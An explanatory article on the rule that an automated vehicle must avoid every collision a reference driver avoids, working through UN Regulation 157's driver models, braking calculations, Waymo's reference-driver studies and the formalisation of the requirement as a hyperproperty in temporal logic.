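# Requiring a car to avoid every collision a reference driver avoids: the logic of the requirement and the limits of proving it

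## What does a rule that measures a car against a reference driver require?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, drive it without a human steering or braking. Over the past few years, many of the regulators who approve such vehicles have chosen the standard that a vehicle should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. One way to make this standard exact is to model such a driver, put the model and the vehicle in the same traffic situation, and require the vehicle to avoid every collision the model avoids. The model is called the *reference driver*, and the requirement is called the *comparative requirement*.

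Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car travelling at 20 metres per second cuts in from the next lane. The automated vehicle brakes too late and runs into the car's rear. Whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash depends partly on facts in the recorded data, such as how large the gap was and how fast the other car came across. It also depends on how soon a good driver notices a drifting car and how long the foot takes to reach the brake, which the data don't show. Experts could reasonably disagree about each of these times by a few tenths of a second, and at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by a metre every tenth of a second. A rule that measures the vehicle against a good driver therefore has to set both times in advance.

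### The driver models in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets them for automated lane keeping systems, which hold a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The central duty is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

Neither "foreseeable" nor "preventable" comes with a number, so de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, warned that developers and approval authorities might disagree about what the duty covers. They proposed calling a situation foreseeable if drivers meet it more often, per hour of driving, than some threshold. For "preventable" they followed the regulation's annex, which separates preventable from unpreventable collisions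 by simulating a human driver. That driver was "skilled and attentive" in the 2021 text and is "competent and careful" in the text that came into force in January 2023. The drafters expect automated systems to avoid some collisions that this simulated driver could not.

The annex covers three situations: the cut-in, the cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one) and sudden braking by the car ahead. It offers two driver models as guidance for these situations. Their parameters for a cut-in are as follows.

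| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a reaction | The other car's centre strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane; the driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and sees danger if a collision is less than 2 s away | The other car is moving sideways onto a collision course, and the gap is shorter than comfortable braking calls for |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
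| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full braking | 12.65 m/s³ |
| Strongest braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), or 0.85 g once the two cars fully overlap | 6 m/s², with 4 m/s² as the comfortable level |

Now put the cut-in through Performance model 1. The clock starts when the other car's centre is 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. For the next 1.15 seconds (0.4 to judge the risk, 0.75 to get to the brake) the gap shrinks at 10 metres per second, which uses up 11.5 m. Another 5.5 m go while the braking builds up to 7.6 m/s². Full braking then removes the remaining speed difference within 3.9 m. So the model driver needs a gap of about 21 m when the clock starts. With 22 m it gets away with a metre to spare, and with 18 m it hits the other car at a closing speed of nearly 7 metres per second. Under the comparative requirement, the automated vehicle must avoid the collision in the 22 m cut-in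 and may have one in the 18 m cut-in. (The regulation as a whole asks for a bit more than this, since a further sentence obliges the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.)

Performance model 2 does better in the 18 m cut-in. If the other car drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, it starts to move 0.375 seconds before the clock of Performance model 1 starts, when the gap is still almost 22 m. Performance model 2 reacts to that first movement and has a little over 14 m left after its 0.75-second delay. Braking at the comfortable 4 m/s² needs about 14 m, so even comfortable braking is just enough, and the model brakes harder when the gap becomes critical. A manufacturer may take guidance from either model, so even within one regulation, which collisions the automated vehicle must avoid depends on the reference driver the manufacturer picks.

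The main text of the regulation also contains a rule for cut-ins that involves no simulated driver. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. The first term accounts for braking at 6 m/s², which removes the closing speed over a distance of v²/(2 × 6). Without braking, the gap would shrink by that distance in v/(2 × 6) seconds. The second term allows for delay. For the cut-in above, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. This is less than 21 m mostly because the gap is measured later, when the other car is already crossing. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches the 0.3 m point.

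A *scenario* is the starting situation and everything the driver does not control, which here means the road and its grip, the initial speeds and gap, and the other car's path. A *run* is one execution of a system, such as one drive by the automated vehicle through the cut-in, from first drift to standstill or crash. The *trace* of a run is the record of its observable events over time, such as the speeds and the gap at every hundredth of a second. Each of the two driver models in Regulation 157 produces exactly one run for a given scenario, so the question of whether the reference driver avoids the collision has one answer, which anyone can calculate by hand.

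### The standard of June 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, approved requirements for automated driving in general, not just lane keeping on motorways, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The package has two parts, each under a different treaty. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, identify as No. 26 and date to 24 June. It applies to manufacturers through each country's own law; Canada, for example, is likely to update its domestic standards over the coming years. The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement.

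As of December 2026, the draft regulation is not yet law. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 or shortly after.

The standard in the two texts is nearly the same. The draft Global Technical Regulation, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) summarised it in January, wanted systems free from unreasonable safety risk and performing at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver. The draft UN Regulation wants the system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver"; the quotation comes from the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026),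 a consultation paper. The sentence opens with the words "As a general concept", and these matter. They introduce a comparator, without a simulated driver or a table of parameters. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted both texts, explained to the World Forum in March 2026 that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its structured safety argument and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The explanation appears in the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). (UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, under which the World Forum works.)

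Guidance on how a manufacturer can show that it meets the general concept is still being drafted. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one amendment to the draft, which would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. The amendment gives examples of approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour, and it allows manufacturers to combine them, with no presumption that any one is better. Under the timetable in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum is due to consider the guidance for adoption in March 2027.

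British law uses much the same reference driver, with the adjectives reversed. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to have a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent ...", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without such vehicles. The section was still not in force in the August 2026 copy of the Act. It places the duty on the transport secretary, so the Act itself does not specify which collisions a vehicle must avoid.

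In its June consultation, the Department for Transport favoured judging vehicles by their behaviour. Its ten draft principles cover matters such as vehicle control, anticipation of hazards, predictability and consideration for vulnerable road users. An assessor would judge the vehicle somewhat as a driving examiner judges a candidate. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. Deployments in Britain are too small to yield statistically significant results soon, and collisions can be counted only after the vehicles are on the road.

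The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, instead defines a risk as unreasonable if the *overall* level of risk is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Regulation 157 has a similar definition, but the comparison is with a competently and carefully driven vehicle.

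A rule that sets an overall level of risk lets a vehicle offset some crashes by avoiding others. A vehicle that avoids a hundred crashes the reference driver would have had, but has one equally severe crash the driver would have avoided, is far safer overall. It still fails the comparative requirement, because that one crash is a breach. A vehicle could also meet the requirement in every scenario and still get into more dangerous scenarios than a careful human would, since the comparison begins only once the scenario is given. The scenario-by-scenario requirement is therefore one interpretation of "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver", and neither the UN texts nor the British Act imposes it in general. It is still attractive to an approval authority because a claim that a vehicle meets it is precise enough to be proved false, and the authority can look for violations before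 the vehicle carries anyone.

### Which reference driver?

The internal design of the reference driver strongly affects what one can prove about the comparison. The models in Regulation 157 are relatively simple, with a threshold, a delay and a braking curve. Manufacturers have built more complex ones.

Waymo, which operates driverless vehicles in the United States, has used a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo describes it as a model of *when* a human might react to a threat. Its response time depends on how the situation unfolds, whereas Regulation 157 uses a constant 0.75 seconds. This complicates a proof moderately. If the model gives one response time per scenario, and the evasive manoeuvre that follows is also fixed, the car is still compared with a single run of the reference driver. If the model gives a range of response times, each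 value produces a different run, and only some of those runs may end in a collision.

In 2026 Waymo and the Delft University of Technology presented a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which also models what the driver believes and which manoeuvre they choose. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. At each time step, the simulated driver estimates where the other vehicle is from its apparent size and how fast that size is growing. The driver then imagines a random set of possible futures for the other vehicle, weighted towards those in which it obeys the norms of the road. If those futures go badly under the current plan, a quantity the researchers call surprise accumulates. When surprise crosses a threshold, the driver generates a batch of new plans, again partly at random,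 and adopts the one with the best expected outcome, which may be to brake, swerve or do both.

Random draws can make the same starting situation unfold differently, so Schumann and colleagues report how likely the simulated driver is to brake and stay behind a braking car at a given speed and distance. At 15 metres per second with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, it typically just brakes. In an example at 25 metres per second with a gap of one second, it brakes and steers towards the opposite lane. They tuned the parameters by hand on two types of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that strays across, and then tested the model unchanged on a third, a car that fails to yield at an intersection. In all three, the other vehicle does not react to the simulated driver, so the scenario stays the same from run to run, unlike in real traffic.

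ReD describes a human driver more fully than a fixed delay and a braking curve do, but it is harder to use in a logical requirement because "the collisions the reference driver avoids" is no longer a definite list. de Gelder and Op den Camp faced the same difficulty with a driver model that has random elements. Their method gives each scenario a probability of collision and counts a collision as preventable if the driver's chance of avoiding it exceeds a chosen threshold. This is workable, but it replaces a yes-or-no comparison between runs with a statement about probabilities.

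### Sixteen cases, and all cases

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the Waymo system with the NIEON driver in simulations based on reconstructed fatal crashes. The crashes involved human drivers and took place over ten years in the area of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. Each simulation put the Waymo system or NIEON in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. Across 16 simulated conflicts, the Waymo system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON made another five collisions less severe and had no effect on one. The Waymo system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

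These totals alone would not show that the Waymo system met the comparative requirement even in the 16 conflicts, because the twelve collisions it avoided might not include all ten that NIEON avoided. But Scanlon and colleagues also report that the system had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every simulated event. The risk cannot have been lower where NIEON had already avoided the crash, so presumably the system was no worse there. On that reading, it avoided every collision that NIEON avoided. This is a strong result because NIEON, as the researchers note, is more consistently attentive than any real person. At least one of the researchers, Engström, works for Waymo, so the developer was involved in the assessment. The study also compares a finite number of cases, so it does not establish what would have happened in a seventeenth conflict, or in one of the sixteen if the gap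 had been two metres shorter.

The requirement covers every scenario in its scope, and in the motorway cut-in the gap alone can take infinitely many values. Two families of methods aim to prove claims this broad. In *model checking*, an engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and a property the model should have, and a program automatically examines every behaviour the model allows. If the program finishes, it either confirms that the property holds for all of them or finds a behaviour that violates it, usually as a run the engineer can replay.

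*Deductive proof* works as proofs in mathematics do. One derives the property from the equations of motion and the control program by logical rules, with letters standing for the speeds and distances. The arithmetic for Performance model 1 is easy to redo in this way. With closing speed v and full braking b, the gap that the model driver needs is

v²/(2b) + 1.45v − 0.015b,

and this holds for every closing speed between roughly 3 and 14 metres per second. Now take an automated vehicle that brakes with the same build-up and the same strength, but needs a total of d seconds, from the same starting moment, before its brakes begin to act. Its gap is v²/(2b) + (d + 0.3)v − 0.015b. Subtract one expression from the other and only (1.15 − d)v is left. Whenever d is at most 1.15 seconds, the vehicle therefore avoids every cut-in collision of this kind that the reference driver avoids, at any gap and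 at any closing speed in the range, and nobody has to simulate a single one.

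## Why can the rule not be checked on one drive at a time?

An approval authority can check some requirements against the recording of a single drive. If the requirement is "the vehicle never collides", a recording that ends in a crash shows a breach, whatever happens on other drives. The authority cannot check "the vehicle collides only where the reference driver also collides" in this way, because the recording does not show what the reference driver would have done. In the motorway cut-in with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a crash from a gap of 18 m is acceptable against Performance model 1, but a crash from a gap of 22 m is a breach. Yet the two recordings may look much alike, with the vehicle braking too late and hitting the car ahead.

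### Trace properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the standard definitions for this difference. It models a system as the set of all traces it can produce. Every trace is infinitely long. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever, so a car that has crashed stays crashed. A *trace property* is a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system with trace set T has the property P if T ⊆ P, meaning each of its traces is acceptable on its own. For example, the property "never collides" is the set of all traces without a collision.

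A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. Each member is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system, and a system with trace set T has the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Whether a trace is acceptable can therefore depend on the system's other traces. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service's response time. "In each execution, the mean response time is under one second" is a trace property, because an auditor can check each execution separately. "The mean over all executions is under one second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a system can meet it despite a slow execution if the others are fast enough. The European rule on the *overall* level of risk is a hyperproperty for the same reason.

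Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give an example closer to driving. A robot has to cross a grid of cells to a target in the fewest possible steps without entering certain forbidden cells. One trace shows whether the robot reached the target and avoided the forbidden cells, but checking whether it took the shortest route requires comparing that trace with the other traces that reach the target. Whether a car's run meets the comparative requirement also depends on another run, but that run is the reference driver's.

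### Writing the requirement as a formula

Before a program can check the requirement, someone has to write it in a formal language. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL for requirements that compare traces. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one trace at a time. LTL starts from *atomic propositions*, statements that are true or false at each step, such as b for "the vehicle is braking" and c for "the vehicle has collided". The usual logical connectives combine them: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then) and ↔ (exactly when). Temporal operators relate the steps of a trace. X b means b holds at the next step, and b U c means c holds now or at some later step and b holds at every step until then. F c means c holds now or at some later step, and G b means b holds now and at every later step. The requirement that the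 vehicle never collides is written G ¬c.

HyperLTL puts quantifiers over traces in front of such a formula. ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "there is a trace π such that". Because a formula can now refer to several traces, each proposition has a subscript naming its trace, so b_π means that the vehicle is braking on trace π. The temporal operators move along all the traces together, one step at a time.

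A system with only two traces is enough to see how this works. On both, another car drifts towards the vehicle's lane at every step (proposition s). On trace t₁ the vehicle brakes from the second step onwards, and on t₂ from the third. Consider the formula

∀π ∀π′. G(s_π ↔ s_π′) → G(b_π ↔ b_π′).

It requires the same braking on any two drives with the same drift. The system fails it. Put t₁ for π and t₂ for π′, and the drift agrees throughout, but at the second step the vehicle is braking on t₁ and not on t₂. Neither trace is at fault by itself. Now change the second quantifier and ask for different braking:

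∀π ∃π′. G(s_π ↔ s_π′) ∧ F(b_π ↔ ¬b_π′).

This formula requires every drive to have a counterpart with the same drift and, at some step, different braking. The system satisfies it because t₁ and t₂ are each other's counterparts. If an engineer changes the software so that only t₁ remains, the same-braking formula becomes true and the different-braking formula becomes false.

The comparative requirement also needs a ∀ followed by an ∃:

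∀π ∃ρ. (veh_π ∧ F c_π) → (ref_ρ ∧ same(π, ρ) ∧ F c_ρ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀π | Whichever trace π one picks |
| ∃ρ | one can find a trace ρ, possibly a different one for each π |
| veh_π | π is a trace of the automated vehicle |
| F c_π | π contains a collision at some step |
| → | If everything to the left is true, everything to the right must be true |
| ref_ρ | ρ is a trace of the reference driver |
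| same(π, ρ) | At every step, π and ρ agree on all the scenario inputs, such as the other car's path; short for G applied to a list of ↔ comparisons |
| F c_ρ | ρ contains a collision at some step |

In words, for every vehicle trace that ends in a collision, there is a reference-driver trace with the same scenario inputs that also ends in one. If π is a vehicle trace without a collision, the left side is false, so any ρ satisfies the formula. The two collisions need not happen at the same step, because each has its own F. If ∃ρ came before ∀π, a single reference-driver crash would have to match every crash of the vehicle, so the vehicle could crash in only one scenario.

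If the reference driver has exactly one run per scenario, the formula is equivalent to "avoid every collision the reference driver avoids", because the existential quantifier has only one run to range over. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023) notes that such quantifiers become meaningful once there is nondeterminism, which here means several possible reference runs in one scenario. The formula then accepts the vehicle's crash if at least one of those runs collides, whereas a stricter rule would accept it only if all of them did.

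### Two systems in one formula

Both quantifiers of a HyperLTL formula range over the traces of a single system, but the comparative requirement concerns two systems. Clarkson and Schneider considered this problem for *diversity*, a security policy under which several systems do the same job but are implemented differently. They treated the policy as a hyperproperty of one large system, the product, in which each state combines one state from each component.

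A simpler construction combines the two models into one system. Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour (2020), in *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, describe it briefly, and Goudsmid (2021), in *Compositional Model-Checking of Multi-Properties*, gives the details and a proof. Each model is a Kripke structure, a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, in which every state lists the propositions that are true there. A run follows the arrows from a starting state. The construction places the two diagrams side by side with no arrows between them, and adds the label veh to every state of the vehicle and the label ref to every state of the reference driver. A run can never leave the diagram it starts in, so its trace has that diagram's label at every step and is otherwise unchanged. The combined system therefore has exactly the traces of the two original systems, each with its label.

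The label veh_π belongs to the left of the arrow, among the conditions, and ref_ρ to the right, among the things ρ has to satisfy, but they are easy to misplace. Without ref_ρ, every crash of the vehicle can serve as its own match, since it has the same scenario inputs as itself and ends in a collision. The formula is then true of any vehicle, however badly it drives. Moving ref_ρ to the left of the arrow has the same effect, because one can then pick a vehicle trace as ρ, which makes the left side false and the whole formula true.

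Some logics avoid the labels by letting the quantifiers range over different models. Hsu and colleagues give each trace variable its own set of traces, which they use to compare a concurrent implementation of a data structure with a sequential one. Goudsmid's MultiLTL marks each quantifier with the model it refers to. With V for the vehicle and R for the reference driver, the requirement becomes

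∀ⱽπ ∃ᴿρ. F c_π → (same(π, ρ) ∧ F c_ρ).

Goudsmid shows how to translate a model-checking problem from either logic into the other, so the choice doesn't affect which requirements one can check. The version with several models is easier to read and lets an engineer simplify the vehicle model and the reference driver model separately.

### The objection that the reference driver is already fixed

There is a good objection to calling the comparative requirement a hyperproperty at all. A regulator publishes the reference driver before any manufacturer brings in a vehicle. Let R be the set of the reference driver's traces, and define P_R as the set of all traces π that meet the following condition:

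if π ends in a collision, then some ρ in R has the same scenario inputs as π and also ends in a collision.

The condition involves only π and R, not the vehicle's other traces. A vehicle whose set of traces is V meets the comparative requirement exactly when every trace in V meets the condition, or V ⊆ P_R. This is Clarkson and Schneider's definition of satisfying a trace property, so the authority can check the rule on one drive at a time after all.

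The objection is right. With Performance model 1 and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, P_R contains all the cut-in traces without a collision, plus those with a collision in which the gap was under about 21 m when the clock started. An official who knows that threshold can judge each recording on its own. Clarkson and Schneider call the set of all subsets of a trace property P the *lift* of P, a hyperproperty that adds nothing to P. As a demand on the vehicle alone, the comparative requirement is the lift of P_R.

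The same argument fails for many other requirements with a ∀ followed by an ∃. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) defines their general form. A set of traces has such a hyperproperty if, for every trace in the set, *the same set* contains another trace that stands in a given relation to it. An example is noninference, a security policy that Clarkson and colleagues express in HyperLTL. For every trace of a program, there must be another trace in which a dummy value replaces all the secret inputs and everything public stays the same. The second trace has to come from the program under assessment, so nobody can write down the set of acceptable traces before seeing the program. The comparative requirement looks for the second trace in R, which the vehicle's manufacturer can't change. (The robot on the grid is closer to the vehicle than to noninference. Once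 someone has worked out from the map that the shortest route takes twelve steps, say, "arrive within twelve steps" is a trace property.)

All this depends on having a specified R. The two models in Regulation 157 each provide one. The "competent and careful human driver" of the draft 2026 regulation does not, as long as the phrase stands for a general concept. Sogokon and colleagues discussed aviation rules that refer to pilots of a certain level of skill, and judged that requirements of this kind could not yet be formalised. A regulator can avoid the problem by replacing the human with a model, but must then defend the model.

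Regulation 157 also lets the manufacturer choose between two models, so it matters that the requirement is still a hyperproperty of the *pair*, vehicle and reference driver together. To prove this by contradiction, join the two systems under labels as before, and suppose there is a fixed set Q of labelled traces such that a joined system meets the requirement exactly when all its traces are in Q. Let t be a vehicle trace that ends in a crash in the 18 m cut-in, with the other car drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. Performance model 1 crashes there too, so a vehicle whose only trace is t meets the requirement with Performance model 1 as the reference driver, and t must be in Q. The traces of Performance model 2 are also in Q, because any vehicle that never crashes meets the requirement with Performance model 2 as the reference driver. Joining t with the traces of Performance model 2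 therefore gives a system whose traces are all in Q, which should meet the requirement. But Performance model 2 avoids the crash in the 18 m cut-in, so the pair breaches the requirement, and no such Q can exist.

Even with R fixed, deciding whether a trace belongs to P_R still involves the work that ∃ρ stands for. If the vehicle collides in the trace, someone has to find a run of the reference driver that collides in the same scenario or show that there is none. With Performance model 1 this takes one calculation. Suppose instead that the model driver's 0.75-second delay could be anything from 0.5 to 1 second. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the driver would then need a gap of between 18.5 and 23.5 m, depending on the delay. A vehicle's crash from 22 m is now in P_R, because a driver with a 0.9-second delay needs about 22.5 m and would also crash. That delay is a *witness*, a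 value that shows an existential claim to be true. A crash from 24 m is not in P_R, but proving this means ruling out every delay in the range, and simulating any finite number of drivers would leave some delays untried. In this example it is enough to check the slowest driver, who needs the longest gap. By contrast, Waymo's ReD model uses random draws and probably has no single run that is the worst in every scenario.

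For models with finitely many states, a program can construct P_R. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) describes the method for a single system. The program first builds an automaton, a finite machine that reads traces, to accept exactly the pairs (π, ρ) that satisfy the formula. It then erases ρ from every pair, so that the resulting automaton accepts π exactly when some suitable ρ exists. Finally, it checks that this automaton accepts all the system's traces. For a requirement such as noninference, the program has to repeat the construction for each new system, because ρ comes from that system. With a fixed reference driver, an authority could in principle construct the automaton for P_R once and use it for every vehicle that manufacturers submit.

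### Refinement

Software engineers have long worked with a relation of the same form. A specification often leaves choices open. "Start braking within one second", for example, permits many different traces. An implementation *refines* the specification if, for every trace of the implementation, the specification permits a matching trace. One of Goudsmid's examples has a high-level program and two low-level versions of it, which differ in details such as memory layout to make attacks harder. For every trace of a low-level version, there must be a trace of the high-level program with the same input and, when both have ended, the same output. The objection about a fixed reference driver applies here too, because once the specification is fixed, refinement just means that its set of traces contains the implementation's.

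The comparative requirement asks for much less of a match. It asks for one only if the vehicle collides, and then only in the scenario and in the fact that there was a collision. The vehicle may swerve where the reference driver never would, or brake harder than the model driver can. Clarkson and Schneider allow for such differences in detail with an *interpretation function*, which turns each trace of the implementation into a more abstract one before the comparison. For the comparative requirement, one can use a function that keeps the scenario and whether there was a collision, apply it to both systems, and discard everything else. Write C(V) for the set of scenarios in which at least one run of the vehicle collides, and C(R) for the set in which at least one run of the reference driver does. The whole requirement then comes down to

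C(V) ⊆ C(R).

A vehicle that refines the reference driver in the full sense satisfies this requirement, because each of its crashes is also a possible crash of the reference driver. But a vehicle can satisfy the requirement without refining the reference driver in this sense, and it should be able to, because driving better than the reference driver requires doing things the reference driver doesn't do.

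### What happens when the models change

Removing runs from a vehicle can shrink C(V) but can't enlarge it, so a vehicle that met the requirement still meets it. Early in development, engineers may know only that the brakes will begin to act between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds after the clock starts. If they prove the requirement for a model that allows the whole range, they can later settle on any delay within it without a new proof.

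Many hyperproperties don't allow this. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that they must not depend on the secret. If its choices are removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy. The different-braking formula failed for a similar reason when only t₁ remained, because t₁ needed t₂ as its match. Under the comparative requirement, the matches are runs of the reference driver, so removing vehicle runs removes none of them. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing traces is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a set of traces has the hyperproperty, so do all its subsets. Every lift of a trace property is subset-closed.

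This guarantee has limits. A software update usually replaces runs with new ones, so the old proof doesn't cover the updated vehicle, even if the update makes it brake earlier in most scenarios. A vehicle that does not drive on motorways has no runs in the cut-in scenario, so it can't fail there.

Adding runs to the reference driver can only make the ∀∃ form of the requirement easier to meet, because C(R) can only grow. For example, if the reference driver's delay ranges from 0.5 to 1 second, extending the range to 1.5 seconds raises the largest gap from which the vehicle is allowed to crash from 23.5 to 28.5 m at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. Adding drivers who react faster would not offset this, because the crashes they avoid don't remove any scenario from C(R). A regulator who tries to represent the variety of careful drivers more fully therefore risks setting the standard by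 the slowest of them. In the extreme case, a reference driver that may do anything, including never braking, makes every rear-end crash in the cut-in acceptable.

Mistakes in the model of the reference driver can therefore make the test too lenient or too strict. If the model includes a run that no competent and careful driver would produce, a vehicle that should fail may pass. If it leaves out a run that such a driver might well produce, the manufacturer may have to prevent a crash that the standard was meant to allow.

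## Must the reference driver always avoid the collision, or only sometimes?

If a model driver's delay can be anything from 0.5 to 1 second, the driver may crash in one run of a cut-in and avoid the crash in another run of the same cut-in. "A collision the reference driver avoids" could then mean one the driver avoids on every run, on most runs, or on at least one run, and the choice has a large effect on how well the automated vehicle has to drive.

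A small braking example shows how large. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no regulation. A car cuts in at a gap of d metres, and the follower is closing on it at w metres per second. The follower responds after t seconds and then brakes at a constant b m/s², at full strength from the first moment. During the response the gap shrinks by wt, and the braking removes the closing speed over a further w²/(2b). The follower therefore collides if

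wt + w²/(2b) > d.

The automated vehicle responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The reference driver brakes harder, at 7.5 m/s², but takes 0.7 to 1.5 seconds to respond. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 7.5 m before responding and 18.75 m while braking, so it needs a gap of 26.25 m. The reference driver travels 10.5 to 22.5 m before responding and 15 m while braking, so they need a gap of 25.5 to 37.5 m.

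Now suppose the other car cuts in at 26 m. The vehicle falls 25 centimetres short of avoiding a collision. The reference driver avoids the crash with the fastest response but collides with the slowest. Did the vehicle breach the comparative requirement?

### Four readings

The answer depends on which of four readings the regulator intends. As in the previous section, V marks a quantifier over the vehicle's traces and R marks a quantifier over the reference driver's.

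| Reading | What it requires in each scenario | In symbols | The 26 m cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | If any run of the reference driver avoids the collision, every run of the vehicle avoids it | ∀ⱽπ ∀ᴿρ. (same(π, ρ) ∧ ¬F c_ρ) → ¬F c_π | Fails |
| Lenient | If any run of the vehicle collides, some run of the reference driver collides too | ∀ⱽπ ∃ᴿρ. F c_π → (same(π, ρ) ∧ F c_ρ) | Holds |
| Weak | If any run of the reference driver avoids the collision, some run of the vehicle avoids it too | ∀ᴿρ ∃ⱽπ. ¬F c_ρ → (same(π, ρ) ∧ ¬F c_π) | Fails |
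| Probabilistic | The vehicle is no more likely to collide than the reference driver | P_V(s) ≤ P_R(s) for every scenario s | Fails, 100% against 96% |

The 96% figure also depends on the assumption that all response times between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds are equally likely. From 26 m, the reference driver collides if 15t + 15 > 26, which is true when the response time t is above 0.733 seconds. Those response times make up 0.767 of the 0.8 seconds in the range, or about 96%.

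One cut-in is a narrow test, so consider all gaps at once. The vehicle breaches the strict reading at some gap exactly when it needs more room than the fastest reference response, because at any gap between the two it collides and the fast driver doesn't. It therefore meets the strict reading at every gap if

0.5w + w²/12 ≤ 0.7w + w²/15.

This simplifies to w²/60 ≤ 0.2w, or w ≤ 12 metres per second. The lenient reading compares the vehicle with the slowest response, so 1.5 replaces 0.7. The condition becomes w²/60 ≤ w, or w ≤ 60 metres per second. Against the same reference driver, the same vehicle fails one reading above a closing speed of 43 km/h and the lenient reading above 216 km/h. A lane keeping system with a top speed of 130 km/h can't close at more than 36 metres per second on a car that is moving forwards, so this vehicle could never breach the lenient reading in a cut-in.

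The weak and strict readings give the same limit, 12 metres per second, only because this vehicle has a single run in each scenario, so "some run" and "every run" mean the same thing. If its response time varied between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the run with the shortest response time would need only 24.75 m at 15 metres per second. In the 26 m cut-in, the weak reading would then hold, but the strict one would still fail.

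Security researchers face a similar choice when a program can behave in several ways. Finkbeiner describes two policies for keeping secrets from an observer. *Observational determinism* is a ∀∀ formula that requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to the observer. A program that makes any visible random choice fails it, even if the choice is unrelated to a secret. *Generalised noninterference* ends with an existential quantifier and allows such choices. It requires only that, for any secret and any visible behaviour, some run combines the two.

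### When the readings agree

The strict and lenient readings are equivalent if the reference driver has exactly one run per scenario. To prove this, take any scenario and call that run r. Under the strict reading, if r avoids the collision, every run of the vehicle avoids it. Since every run either avoids the collision or collides, this is equivalent to the contrapositive that if some run of the vehicle collides, r collides, which is the lenient reading. If the vehicle also has exactly one run per scenario, the weak reading is equivalent to the other two.

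The proof requires only that exactly one of "some run avoids" and "some run collides" is true. This also holds if the driver has many runs that all end the same way. At 15 metres per second, every reference response ends in a crash from a gap below 25.5 m, and none does from 37.5 m or more. The "always" and "sometimes" readings can therefore give different results only for gaps between 25.5 m and 37.5 m.

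The readings give very different results if the reference driver has no run at all. This can easily happen. For example, neither model in Regulation 157 defines what the driver does if a pedestrian has got onto the motorway. Under both the strict and weak readings, the vehicle may hit the pedestrian, because no run of the reference driver avoids the collision. Under the lenient reading, the vehicle may crash only if the reference driver has a matching crash. There is none, so the vehicle must avoid every collision in the scenario. The probabilistic reading gives no answer, because P_R has no value.

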